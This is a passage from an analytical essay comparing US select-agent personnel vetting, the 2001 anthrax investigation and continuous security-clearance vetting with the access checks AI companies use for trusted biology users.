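A records check also misses what nobody has recorded. Before Diane Thompson poisoned her colleagues, investigators had not connected her with her boyfriend's illness, and Mitsuru Suzuki's resentment of his superiors was not an offence. A check like the FBI's would have revealed neither. It could find a criminal record, an immigration problem or a name known to the intelligence agencies, but it cannot measure or predict a grievance.

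US databases may also contain little about a scientist who spent most of her career abroad, particularly if her worst conduct led to a quiet dismissal rather than a conviction. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence about a recent arrival than about someone who has lived in the United States for thirty years.

Approval lasts at most three years, although the 2002 statute only requires institutions to resubmit people's names at least once every five years, according to the U.S. Code. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, institutions must also assess whether each person is suitable.

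When a scientist loses access, the Responsible Official must immediately tell the government and explain why. If the scientist is also approved to visit another registered laboratory, that laboratory must be told too. This simple rule addresses a problem that AI companies have not visibly solved. An institute might remove a troubled employee from its OpenAI account, but unless somebody passes on the reason, he could apply to Anthropic through his next employer with a clean record.

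### Inspections and missing vials

At the end of 2024, the programme oversaw 230 institutions. Academic institutions made up 36% of them, state and local government 29%, companies 17%, federal bodies 13% and private non-profits 5%. About half were registered for Tier 1 agents.

Inspectors made 196 visits that year, some of them unannounced. They did not suspend or revoke any registration, but they referred one institution for investigation because of problems with its inventory and records. The programme concludes that most institutions follow the rules. But a regulator that seldom imposes its strongest penalties may instead be too lenient, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right without independent inspections.

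Institutions reported no thefts and nine losses. One institution found its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to faulty records, such as failing to note that staff had used or destroyed a sample. The programme referred 14 matters to the FBI, including all nine losses. The other five were two discoveries of agents in the wrong place or missing from the inventory, a trespasser, a suspected phishing email, and a former employee associated with a loss.

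This record is reassuring about 2024, since none of the 14 matters was a known attack. But it depends on inventories, which are a poor defence against theft of living material. An insider could take a small amount of a culture without changing the recorded number of vials, then grow more. The absence of reported thefts is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for material that can't be grown.

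The programme can also oversee only the sites it knows about. Since 2003, people have discovered listed agents at unregistered sites at least 100 times, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a secondhand summary of a government notice. An AI company has an advantage here, since it runs its model on computers it controls or rents and should therefore have a complete list of approved accounts.

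### How the AI companies' checks compare

The two systems ask some of the same questions, but the government can demand an answer and test it against its own records.

| | Select-agent rules | AI companies' schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A crime to possess a listed agent without registration | A contract between the company and its customer |
| Who goes through a check | Everyone who can reach the agent, the Responsible Official, and the owners or controllers of many private institutions | Often one applicant or administrator, with the institution answering for its other users |
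| Records available | Criminal, immigration and intelligence records | Identity documents, public registers and the institution's assurances |
| Inspection | Visits to the laboratory, with or without notice | Records of what users ask the model |
| Penalties | Loss of registration, fines and prison | Loss of access and liability under the contract |
| Appeal | A right under federal rules | No equivalent right in federal rules |

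Legal force matters most after an applicant is refused. If the Federal Select Agent Program refuses Brandt, no laboratory in the United States can lawfully give her the virus. A refusal from OpenAI would still leave her free to apply to Anthropic or use a more permissive model that anyone can download. An AI company's refusal therefore protects the public only to the extent that its model is better than whatever she can get elsewhere.

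The threat of a ten-year prison sentence may also deter someone who wants to harm a rival and keep a career, but someone planning mass murder has already accepted much worse. Penalties may do more to make institutions careful, since a university that could lose its registration has a reason to supervise its staff even if it trusts all of them.

AI companies can in some ways inspect a scientist's work better than the government can. A government inspector might visit Brandt's laboratory about once a year, and has to reconstruct the rest from documents. OpenAI can see each question she asks on her approved account, but it can't see what she does at the bench, what she keeps in the freezer, or that a colleague has started to worry about her. A company could ask for a right to visit in its contract, but few institutes would welcome inspectors from a supplier, and the supplier would need biosafety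 experts to make the visit worthwhile.

The value of an appeal depends on the reason for the refusal. Four of the 18 people refused in 2024 appealed, and all four lost. That is unsurprising when a refusal is based on matters of record, because the applicant usually has to show that the record is wrong. An AI company might refuse Brandt because her research purpose looks odd, a judgement that a second reviewer could reasonably reverse, so she needs an appeal more than the select-agent applicants do. But a full explanation of the refusal would also teach an impostor what to change in the next application. As a compromise, the company could send the appeal to an independent scientist who sees the whole file, and give the applicant only a general reason.

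### What a private company could copy

Much of the procedure needs no special legal powers. A company could write most of it into its contracts:

- a named official on the site who goes through the same checks as the users
- a deputy for absences, and a way for staff to report that official to someone else
- checks on everyone who can open an account or give someone else the use of it
- approval for stated work, with quick decisions on changes
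- an expiry date, and prompt notice when someone loses access and why

The rules also contain a model for suppliers that have no government check to rely on. Institutions can hold small quantities of some toxins without registering, but anyone who transfers these toxins must document the recipient's identity and claimed legitimate need. They must also report suspicious activity to the CDC, which can inspect the documents without warning. An AI company is in much the same position as this supplier, and the main difference is that no public authority can show up and ask why it approved a particular customer.

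Other parts require a government. A company can pay for a commercial background check, which may find convictions in public court records, but the company cannot search the FBI's files or ask an intelligence agency whether it suspects Brandt of working for another country. Companies shouldn't have that power, at least without strict limits, because the answer could ruin her career and she would have little chance to challenge it.

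A company could rely on the government's check without seeing the records behind it. Brandt's Responsible Official could confirm that she has current approval, and OpenAI would learn only that the FBI had found nothing disqualifying. This would take very little work for the 8,902 people who had approval at the end of 2024. It would work best in virology, where an applicant who says she handles a listed virus should already have approval.

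However, the law provides this approval only for people who need to handle listed agents, so a company that accepted only approved people would exclude most of the scientists its tier is supposed to help. Some institutes might be tempted to register staff for agents they never intended to use. A separate security risk assessment for AI users would probably require Congress to pass a new law and decide which models and subjects justified the assessment.

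Government involvement would also need to cover the institution. For many private bodies, the current rules require a check on anyone who owns at least half of the organisation or manages its work with listed agents. This gives some protection against front laboratories. Government agencies and accredited public universities are exempt from this check, although their scientists are still checked individually. That exemption may be sensible for a domestic system, but a company that applied it to customers worldwide would also exempt the kind of state institution that ran Biopreparat.

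### The burden on research

The government has acknowledged that the rules could discourage legitimate research. A presidential order reproduced by CustomsMobile noted concerns about their cost and complexity, which arose because departments had their own practices and coordinated them poorly. The order called for identifying the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, now called Tier 1, so that the strictest requirements would not have to apply to the whole list.

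Registration can be slow. Of the 15 new applications that the programme considered in 2024, two dated from 2019, four from 2022 and six from 2023. One of the 2019 applications was approved in 2024, and the applicant withdrew the other. Applicants may cause part of the delay, since they might have to build or alter a laboratory before it can pass inspection. Even so, a five-year wait would make most research plans obsolete.

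Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registration, and the number registered fell in most of those years. The count of withdrawals does not show whether the rules harmed research by driving away scientists who wanted to continue. The three institutions that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, and a decline is welcome if it means that fewer places keep dangerous material they do not use.

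The rules allow for urgent work. A Responsible Official can ask for a faster FBI check during a public health emergency or when a prominent researcher is coming for a short visit. The government can also exempt an institution for 30 days during an emergency, and extend the exemption once. The Federal Select Agent Program met its target of 30 business days for 88% of the 164 final inspection reports it issued in 2025.

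Scientists have also protested against the prosecution of a colleague, the plague researcher Thomas Butler. In *Destroying the Life and Career of a Valued Physician-Scientist*, Murray, Anderson and colleagues (2005) asked whether it had really been necessary. Butler had suggested in a television interview that a set of vials might have gone into the steriliser by mistake. DomPrep, an emergency-preparedness publication, found this casual attitude concerning in a renowned scientist. It also reported that the prosecution's case included improper handling and transport of plague samples, and that a court order had prevented the government from responding to the interview.

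The 2024 figures suggest that when material seems to be missing, the usual cause is a bad record, so a rule that treats each loss as a likely crime would punish many honest people. But nobody can know that a loss is clerical without investigating it. An AI company needs scientists to keep reporting problems. If Brandt expects to lose her account for admitting that a student used her login, she has a good reason to keep quiet. A company could promise lighter treatment for mistakes that users report themselves and reserve severe penalties for concealment.

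Another dispute is about the list itself. A list is easy to follow, because Brandt can look up her virus and know whether the rules apply. But it can leave out dangerous organisms and cover harmless work on the ones it includes. In July 2026, the US government moved its separate policy on research funding away from lists. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must now assess all their work in that field for dangerous outcomes, whatever organism it involves. Institutions that violate the policy can lose funding for up to five years.

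Scientists gave this policy mixed reviews. Even some who want tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will make the rules harder to understand, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The wording may also affect AI users, because OpenAI's defensive programmes exclude gain-of-function research that the current US framework counts as dangerous.

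An AI company can't impose burdens like these as easily as the government can. Virologists who need a listed virus have to follow the select-agent rules, however slow they are, because there is no other lawful source, but they can switch to a different AI model the same day if one company's form is too long. If the checks take months, the company may lose the careful institutions that would have supervised their users well, along with any record of what those users ask.

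## Would vetting have stopped the 2001 anthrax letters?

The US government believes the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist whom the Army had cleared to work with anthrax. If so, the attacker was an insider who had passed a background check, and his history may show which further checks would have stopped him. But he died before any trial, and some of his colleagues have said he was innocent.

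### The letters and the investigation

The attacker posted the letters in two groups. The first, postmarked 18 September 2001, went to the NBC News presenter Tom Brokaw and to the New York Post. Investigators think another letter went to American Media, a publisher in Florida, but nobody found it. The second group, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

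The FBI and postal inspectors worked on the case for seven years. The wording of the letters pointed to Islamist terrorists, but investigators found no link to al-Qaeda. They made preliminary inquiries about 1,040 people and investigated more than 400 of them in depth.

Steven Hatfill attracted the most attention. He had worked at USAMRIID, the Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, until 1999. Eight people gave his name to the FBI in the first four months. He had boasted to co-workers that he knew how to turn anthrax into a weapon, had commissioned a report on attacks by mail, and was taking an antibiotic used against anthrax. The public learned in August 2002 that the FBI was interested in him.

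Investigators eventually accepted innocent explanations for much of this. Hatfill had a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and people who train others in biodefence often write scenarios like his. He sued the government over leaks to the press, and in 2004 a judge ordered federal employees, perhaps as many as 100, to release reporters from any promises of confidentiality, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Confidentiality waivers to be issued in anthrax suit* (2004). In June 2008 the government agreed to pay him $5.8 million, according to a press report reproduced by the US Department of Defense.

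By then genetic tests had led investigators to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades. They had collected 1,070 samples of the strain used in the letters, from every laboratory they knew to hold it. Eight samples contained all four mutations they were looking for, and they used records to trace all eight to a single flask at USAMRIID. Ivins was the flask's custodian, and Hatfill had never had access to the area where the institute kept it.

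Most of the other evidence against Ivins was circumstantial. He had spent long evenings alone in the laboratory before both mailings and couldn't give a scientific reason for it. His vaccine programme had been close to failure, and the attacks revived it. The attacker used a mailbox outside the Princeton offices of a student sorority that Ivins said he was obsessed with. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he took an overdose in July 2008. The Justice Department concluded that he acted alone and closed the case in February 2010.

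### Doubts about the conclusion

The genetic evidence is weaker than the department said. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The results were consistent with Ivins's flask as the original source but did not prove it. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests.

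The National Research Council committee also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill or time needed to prepare the material, which might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. This undermined part of the Justice Department's argument for excluding other suspects. The department had ruled out everyone else with access to the flask partly on the grounds that they lacked the skill or opportunity to prepare the material. The committee did not assess the rest of the criminal case and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

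The FBI had to rule out as many as 419 people who might have had access to the flask of anthrax or to material that Ivins had shared from it, according to an article by journalists from McClatchy, ProPublica and the television programme Frontline, reposted by Truthout as *Secret Reports*. The journalists obtained two confidential security reviews from 2002, one by Sandia National Laboratories and the other by Army auditors. Under the security of the time, any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have carried out a few drops unnoticed.

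A panel of nine experts, mostly psychiatrists, studied Ivins's medical records after his death and supported the department's conclusion. The panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had advised the FBI during the investigation. The Hospitalist objected that professional guidelines warn psychologists against such dual roles because they can bias an opinion. It also objected that Ivins's distasteful behaviour might convince readers of his guilt. Saathoff said in the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* that people very close to Ivins believed he was innocent because Ivins had succeeded in hiding his obsessions. This explanation may be right, but it would allow the panel to dismiss any favourable testimony from people who knew him.

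The panel is more useful on what the Army could have discovered about Ivins, because the panel had access to hundreds of pages of his medical records. A clearance rule can disqualify someone for a psychiatric history whether or not they later commit a crime. A check that found Ivins's history could have prevented the attacks if he was responsible, but if he was not, it would have removed an innocent vaccine researcher and left the real attacker in place.

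### What people knew about Ivins

Different people knew of different warning signs, and they mostly did not talk to one another. The table combines the Justice Department's account with the panel's findings.

| When | What there was to know | Who knew, or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| About 1979, a year before the Army hired him | He showed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist | The psychiatrist, whom he named on disclosure forms |
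| Before 2001 | He had burgled two sorority houses and often drove for hours to look at others | Ivins, who later admitted the visits |
| 1987 | He put question marks beside some questions on a form | Whoever reviewed the form |
| 2000 | He wrote about "delusional" thoughts | Two former colleagues, and the Army, whose computers held the emails |
| 2000 | He reportedly plotted revenge involving poison | People treating him |
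| June 2001 | His dose of antidepressants doubled | His doctor and pharmacy |
| August to October 2001 | He spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory | The institute, from its door records |
| Early 2002 | He tested his building for anthrax without permission, cleaned up what he found and did not report it | Ivins |
| His last months at work | His emotional and physical condition visibly worsened | Colleagues |
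| July 2008 | He threatened in group therapy to kill co-workers | Two therapists, then investigators |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. The claim about poison comes from a therapist who sought court protection from Ivins in July 2008 and was describing another professional's assessment. The question marks seem trivial by comparison. emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a critical blog post, agreed that they should have raised eyebrows but found it odd that a panel was examining them a quarter-century later.

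The last two entries are poor evidence of what vetting could have achieved before the attacks. By 2008 the FBI had searched Ivins's home and put a tracking device on his car, and he knew he was a suspect. One defender argues that the investigation caused his decline. The earlier entries show that he was ill well before the FBI took an interest in him, but an innocent man with the same illness might also have broken down under that pressure.

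### The approvals he kept

Ivins kept the government's trust after the attacks. He examined some of the letter powder for investigators in October 2001, and his work on anthrax later earned him an award for exceptional civilian service. The panel's findings imply that he also kept his Secret-level security clearance and his access to anthrax.

The rules Ivins worked under became much stricter. From November 2003, anyone with access to anthrax had to have passed the FBI's security risk assessment. The Army's institute also adopted a screening programme that year. According to Truthout, people who enter its containment laboratories have regular medical, mental health and behavioural screening, including monitoring of their prescription drugs. Ivins took varying doses of antipsychotic and antidepressant medication from 2000 until his death, when he still worked at the institute.

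If he kept his laboratory access under these rules, the new checks either missed a murderer or correctly cleared a man with a treated illness who could do his job. Supporters of stricter vetting tend to assume the first explanation, which holds only if he was guilty.

### Criminal records

Ivins had a clearance, so the Army must have carried out some kind of background check. A search for convictions would probably have found nothing, because he had committed burglaries but was apparently never convicted of them.

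The FBI's security risk assessment did not exist in 2001, but Ivins would probably have passed it too, because psychiatric treatment is not a ground for refusal. The assessment mostly excludes people for their immigration status or criminal convictions, and nothing suggests that it would exclude an attacker with Ivins's history.

### Medical history

The Army came closest to stopping Ivins through his medical history. CBS News' *Panel* reports that he named the psychiatrist he had seen before he was hired, but that background investigators did not interview her or review her records. According to the panel, those records contained enough to disqualify him from a Secret clearance, and without it he would not have had access to anthrax.

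*Mar. 25* (Lake, 2012), a discussion on a blog about the case, quotes the panel's detailed findings on how the existing vetting failed. Ivins left important facts out of his own reports, investigators did not pursue the inconsistencies or ask for his records, and clinicians did not volunteer what they knew. Privacy law did not prevent disclosure, because Ivins had signed several waivers, although some clinicians may have believed that it did.

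But asking the clinicians might not have given the Army a clear answer. Three of those who treated Ivins before 2001 didn't know he had a clearance and would have advised against it. The psychiatrist who treated him from 2000 to 2008 maintained that he should have full access to agents such as anthrax, even after recommending that he be hospitalised against his will. If the Army had asked only that psychiatrist in the summer of 2001, it might have received a favourable reference.

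A psychiatrist who knows a patient well may see that a frightening fantasy is only a fantasy, but may also want to protect the patient's career or fear losing his trust. The panel therefore wanted to treat such opinions as important but not decisive, and to leave the judgement to trained clinicians who had never treated the person. It also wanted institutions to give access only to people who agreed to release their complete medical records.

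Such a rule would flag many harmless people. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people were approved to work with select agents. If, hypothetically, one in twenty had medical records that looked worrying, the rule would flag about 445 people. Attacks are so rare that probably none of them would ever commit one, and an evaluator would have to tell them apart from a person like Ivins without knowing what any of them would later do.

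Some of the harm from a mistake would fall on people who need treatment. A commenter on Lake's blog argued that an institution that wants fewer severely ill staff should encourage them to see a doctor and respect their confidentiality. If Brandt thought that a course of antidepressants might end her career, she might not ask for one, which would leave her less well but with a cleaner record. Lake replied that it was absurd to put privacy before national security, but a check that leads people to hide illness could weaken security too.

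Checking everyone this thoroughly also takes a lot of work. In 2008 an interviewee told Texas Public Radio that applicants for clearances waive their medical privacy, but that investigators seldom study the records without a particular reason. He thought it impractical to scrutinize everybody more closely and accepted that the system would therefore miss people. In Ivins's case, however, investigators needed only to follow up a name he had given them, which takes much less work than reading every applicant's full medical history and affects fewer people.

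### Reports from supervisors and colleagues

Supervisors could have raised concerns about Ivins, but at work he seemed eccentric and harmless. He sent his most alarming emails in 2000 to two former colleagues, whom he considered his only real friends. They may have reasonably thought that helping someone who confided in them about his mental health mattered more than reporting him to the security office.

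The panel was more critical of how colleagues responded in his last months. Many saw signs that his condition was getting worse, including a black eye from a drunken fall, but did not report them. The panel also found that failures of supervision, documentation and communication had helped him escape scrutiny before and after the attacks. Saathoff told The Washington Times (2011) that nobody seemed to have taken a pattern of unusual behaviour as seriously as they could have.

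When people did make reports, they often named the wrong person. The eight people who suspected Hatfill gave investigators a plausible account of a man who talked constantly about anthrax attacks. The Justice Department investigated and excluded a researcher whose odd behaviour had worried a former colleague, and a foreign-born scientist accused of anti-American views in an anonymous letter. People who make reports like these notice colleagues who are talkative, unpopular or foreign, and may overlook a quiet one with a secret.

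These false leads came when people were looking for the culprit in a notorious crime. Routine reporting would probably produce fewer accusations. Hatfill's experience still shows why an employer has to check a report privately before acting on it. A scientist who has seen a colleague named in the newspapers may decide never to report anyone.

### Access logs

Door records at the institute went back to August 1998 and showed who entered the laboratory and when. From January to July 2001, Ivins spent 8 hours and 48 minutes in the containment laboratory during evenings and weekends, or about an hour and a quarter a month. His evening and weekend time there rose to 11 hours and 15 minutes in August and 31 hours and 28 minutes in September, about 25 times his earlier monthly average.

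A simple monthly comparison would have flagged him. A manager who looked at the August figures in the first week of September could have questioned him before any letter was mailed. The September figures would have come too late for the first mailing but in time for the second. Nobody seems to have made this comparison at the time, and investigators reconstructed the pattern only afterwards.

The manager would then have had to judge his answer. Ivins told investigators that he went to the laboratory to get away from a difficult home life. On five of the nights before the second mailing, he also recorded the health of mice in a colleague's study, which justified at least a short visit. A sympathetic manager might have accepted this and suggested time off. Someone would have had to compare his hours in the laboratory with his notebooks to see that they documented no experiment that needed so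 much time.

That laboratory would have had few false alarms. Fourteen people had access in September and October 2001, and all but one worked almost entirely in normal hours, with documented reasons for the exceptions. A university department where students work all night before a deadline would have many more false alarms.

The main weakness of these reviews is that an attacker who knows about them can get past them by working in the daytime or inventing an experiment. Nobody can say that Ivins's extra hours match the time needed to prepare the material, because that time is so uncertain. If he was innocent, reviewers would have wrongly singled out an unhappy man for working late.

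### Working in pairs

The Army's institute allowed Ivins to work alone. Its auditors found that dangerous germs at the base lacked the military's standard minimum protection for nuclear and chemical weapons. Staff at two of the base's three laboratories did not know about the Army's 22-year-old regulation on hazardous biological materials, and staff at the third ignored it as outdated.

Ivins had sent material from the flask to a commercial laboratory in the Midwest. That laboratory, by contrast, billed every minute of laboratory time to a client, and no researcher was ever there alone. Staff stayed after hours on only four nights in the relevant period, always at least two at a time and with a different team each night. The Justice Department relied on this, among other evidence, to rule out all 42 people who had entered the laboratory.

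A rule like this doesn't flag anyone, so nobody is wrongly accused under it. It also works without anyone knowing who is dangerous. If the attacker prepared the letters in the Army's laboratory, as the department believes, a second person in the room would have made preparing them much harder, whether the attacker was Ivins or somebody else.

The rule burdens everyone who works there. If Brandt needs ten minutes with her animals late on a Sunday, a colleague has to come in too. The commercial laboratory's clients paid for this, but a government or university group might have to give up some of its research.

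Working in pairs also gives little protection against the theft of a small sample, which the team from Sandia warned was hard to detect. Investigators later found 14 withdrawals from Ivins's flask that its official record did not mention. If an attacker took a sample and did the rest of the work elsewhere, a rule requiring pairs in the laboratory would not have stopped that work.

### What one disputed case can show

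If Ivins was responsible, a clearance investigator who followed up the psychiatrist's name would have had the best chance of stopping him, and at an early stage. A manager who reviewed the door records might also have stopped him, but only weeks before the attacks. A criminal record check would probably not have stopped him. These judgements concern one man, and investigators already knew about the attacks when they looked for warning signs in his life. Reading ten years of emails and all the medical records of the other people with access to the flask would have turned up something odd about many of them too.

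The panel studied only Ivins, so its findings can't show whether a history like his predicts an attack. Researchers would also need to know how many scientists with similar histories never hurt anyone. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to derive a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed that one exists. An employer who refused everyone with an obsession and a prescription would be using such a profile.

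The case for restricting solitary work and keeping good access records is stronger than the case for medical screening, because it doesn't depend on who mailed the letters. Screening would have prevented the attacks only if the attacker was Ivins or someone else with a disqualifying history. A requirement to work in pairs would have hindered anyone who needed time alone in that laboratory.

None of the usual checks for trusted AI access would have excluded Ivins, who had a doctorate, a long record of published research and a job at a government institute. An AI company would have had no right to see his medical records and would have been a poor judge of them. A model might have added little to what he could already do, since other specialists considered him one of the country's leading anthrax experts. The greater risk from an AI account would come from a colleague with the same access but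 less skill.

AI companies rely on institutions to vouch for their users, so the most useful finding for them may be that the institute's staff lists were inaccurate. The Sandia team found that the base's personnel database omitted 213 of the institute's employees and still included 80 who had left. New staff could also start work with deadly germs before their background checks were finished. An AI company that accepted such an institute's assurances could have given accounts to people who had left or whose background checks were unfinished. Comparing the list of account holders with the payroll every month would catch some of these errors without requiring access to medical records.

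## Checking people again after they are admitted

Comparing account holders with the payroll catches people who have left, but not someone who stays in the same job and turns malicious. An organisation can check people only at entry, repeat the check at fixed intervals (periodic renewal), or keep checking while they have access (continuous evaluation).

| Approach | Data | Cost | Typical failure |
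|---|---|---|---|
| Check at entry | Identity, qualifications, references and records up to that day | One review per person | Misses everything that happens later |
| Periodic renewal | The same records, brought up to date every few years | One review per person in each cycle | Misses a change until the next renewal |
| Continuous evaluation | Automatic searches for arrests, debts and other events, and reports from colleagues | Constant follow-up, mostly of harmless cases | Misses people who leave no record and hide their plans |

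Some schemes combine fixed-term approvals with checks in between. In 2009, US approvals to work with select agents lasted five years, according to *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. During those five years, the FBI received an automatic notice if police arrested and fingerprinted an approved person, and it compared approved people's names with a terrorism watchlist and other databases about every six months.

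### The gap between renewals

Suppose an AI company renews accounts every three years, and a user who turns malicious is equally likely to do so at any moment in that period. On average, that user's next renewal will be 18 months away, or half the interval.

US security clearances used to leave longer gaps, because the government reinvestigated holders only every five to ten years (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Automatic checks caught problems 2 years 7 months before the next reinvestigation for people with Top Secret clearances, and 7 years 1 month before it for people with Secret clearances, according to the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021). The Top Secret figure is close to half of a five-year interval, as the calculation would predict.

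The 18-month average also holds only if the first renewal detects the change. If each renewal has an independent chance *p* of detecting it, the average wait in months is 18 + 36(1 − *p*)/*p*. That is four and a half years if the chance is one in two, and more than 28 years if it is one in ten. Even these figures are optimistic, because the renewals are not fully independent. If Brandt's grievance never produces a record, the same search will miss it each time.

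An attacker may also need much less than three years. If Brandt prepared for three months, the chance of a renewal falling in that time would be only 1 in 12. Renewal is more useful for ending access that is no longer needed, because it makes the institute reconsider each account.

### Continuous vetting of clearance holders

The US government has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018. DCSA's *What is Continuous Vetting?* describes automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases, along with public records. When a check produces an alert, DCSA staff decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and the agency may help the person resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

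Continuous vetting can be fast. In 2021 DCSA's director, William Lietzau, said the agency would learn of a drunk-driving charge the next day. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reports two more serious cases he described. One employee was wanted for attempted murder, and the alert came five and a half years before the next reinvestigation. Another was under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation. DCSA learned of this three days after enrolling the person, and might otherwise have taken eight years to find out. An agency naturally tells reporters about its best cases, but a periodic check would have been much slower in both.

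The searches also find problems that people do not report. In part of the 2021 fiscal year, DCSA received alerts about 14,000 contractors, and 8,000 of them had not reported the problem as the rules required, according to the trade blog ClearanceJobs. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money.

DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Contractors must still update their security questionnaire every five years (DCSA, 2026). This requirement is sensible because some facts aren't in any database until the person discloses them.

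Following up the alerts takes a lot of work. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them, ExecutiveGov reported, and DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people concerned. The number of open DCSA investigations grew from about 101,000 to 121,000 in the quarter to June 2026, partly because of this work. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform, rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" because delays in improving continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness.

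It is harder to say how many insiders the system has stopped. According to an undated MeriTalk article, the Government Accountability Office found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had required agencies to enrol people without assessing how well the programme performed. The 2026 progress report still measures risk management mainly by enrolment, which had reached 78%. A companion document, the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics* (2026), defines a more useful measure, the share of alerts that nobody had already reported, but this still does not show how many alerts concerned a real threat.

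Like the FBI's check at entry, automatic searches miss whatever nobody has recorded. If Peter Williams's account of himself is true, a search might have found his financial difficulties, but not his burnout or depression.

### One malicious user among 100,000

Suppose a company has 100,000 approved users, one of whom is malicious. It uses a test that catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The test will flag about 1,000 innocent users, and it has a 90% chance of flagging the malicious one. A flagged person therefore has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious, even though the test sounds accurate.

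How the company responds to a flag matters more than the test itself. A flag can justify a closer look, but not much more. If the company closed every flagged account, it would punish about 1,000 innocent people to remove at most one attacker. If it spent a working day reviewing each flag, the work would occupy four or five employees for a year, which is reasonable for a good chance of preventing a mass killing.

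A second check using different information would help a great deal. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, only about 10 innocent people would fail both checks, and the malicious user would fail both 81% of the time. But two searches of the same criminal records would tend to produce the same errors.

Repeating the test would flag more innocent users. If the company ran it every year and the errors were independent, the test would flag nearly 10% of innocent users at least once in ten years. A company that kept every flag on file would gradually accumulate flags on thousands of harmless scientists.

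A more sensitive test makes the problem worse. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) gives the example of a lie detector test used on 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the test is set to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If it is set so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, eight spies pass. The test gives poor results even though malicious people are 100 times as common in this example as in the AI one.

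### What the 2009 reviews concluded

The National Research Council and NSABB both reviewed laboratory security after the FBI concluded in 2008 that Ivins had sent the anthrax letters. One proposal was to require a personnel reliability programme, like those in nuclear and chemical weapons work, for everyone in the country with access to select agents.

According to NSABB, these programmes may begin with a background investigation, medical and psychological evaluations, drug tests, credit checks and sometimes a polygraph. After admission, people typically have annual physical examinations, random drug tests, further psychological evaluations and reviews of their medication. They may have to report problems of their own or of colleagues, and supervisors watch for changes.

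NSABB decided that a compulsory national programme was unnecessary. It found little evidence that the extra assessments could identify insiders, and it feared the assessments would drive talented scientists into other fields or countries. It also thought isolating select-agent researchers from other scientists might increase the insider risk. Institutions could still set up their own programmes, and NSABB asked those that did to monitor the costs and effects.

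After long debate about psychological testing, NSABB found that the tests often detect major mental illness, but that identifying someone with malicious intent is extremely difficult, if not impossible. The National Research Council similarly found no "silver bullet". It noted that integrity tests, which ask about honesty and attitudes to theft, can predict ordinary misconduct at work, but that no research had linked their results to national-security offences.

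Research on terrorists also weakens the case for psychological screening. A review cited by the National Research Council found that mental illness was no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. However, most terrorists have ties to others who share their cause, so this finding is less informative about a scientist who acts alone out of resentment, as Mitsuru Suzuki did.

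Fewer than 1% of applicants failed the FBI check, and the reviews interpreted this differently. NSABB inferred that institutions were already screening people well. The National Research Council was more careful, pointing out that the low number could equally mean the check was too lenient, because nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied. NSABB had also received no briefing on what the anthrax investigation revealed about personnel reliability, so it lacked the evidence about Ivins's medical history that a later panel used to argue for fuller access to records.

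Both reviews put more trust in attentive managers and colleagues. The National Research Council cited research showing that insiders rarely act without warning and that trained colleagues can notice the signs. But these studies, like the later panel's study of Ivins, examined people already thought to have done harm, so they cannot measure how many harmless people show the same signs.

### Suitability checks for Tier 1 agents

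Since 2012, the government has required institutions with Tier 1 agents to keep assessing everyone who has access to those agents. It did not create a national reliability programme, and each institution designs its own procedure, following the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2022).

The institution must have a way for people to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues, and train staff to use it. The guidance suggests staff report threats, signs of drug abuse, marked changes in behaviour, and laboratory work that does not match an official project. It also lists unauthorised work outside normal hours, although this would not have covered Ivins's late nights, because his institute allowed them.

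Institutions can monitor people regularly through annual performance reviews, annual health evaluations, and periodic checks of criminal records and visas. Drug tests and credit checks are optional. If an institution discovers that someone now belongs to a legally restricted category, it must remove that person's access immediately. In other cases, it can suspend access while it investigates.

This flexible approach avoids some of the burdens that worried NSABB, but it makes quality hard to judge. Federal inspectors read the institution's plan and records and interview staff. At a minimum, they check that the institution has a formal programme and has enrolled and trained the right people, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. An institution could pass these checks even if its staff would never report a popular professor.

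### Rechecking AI users

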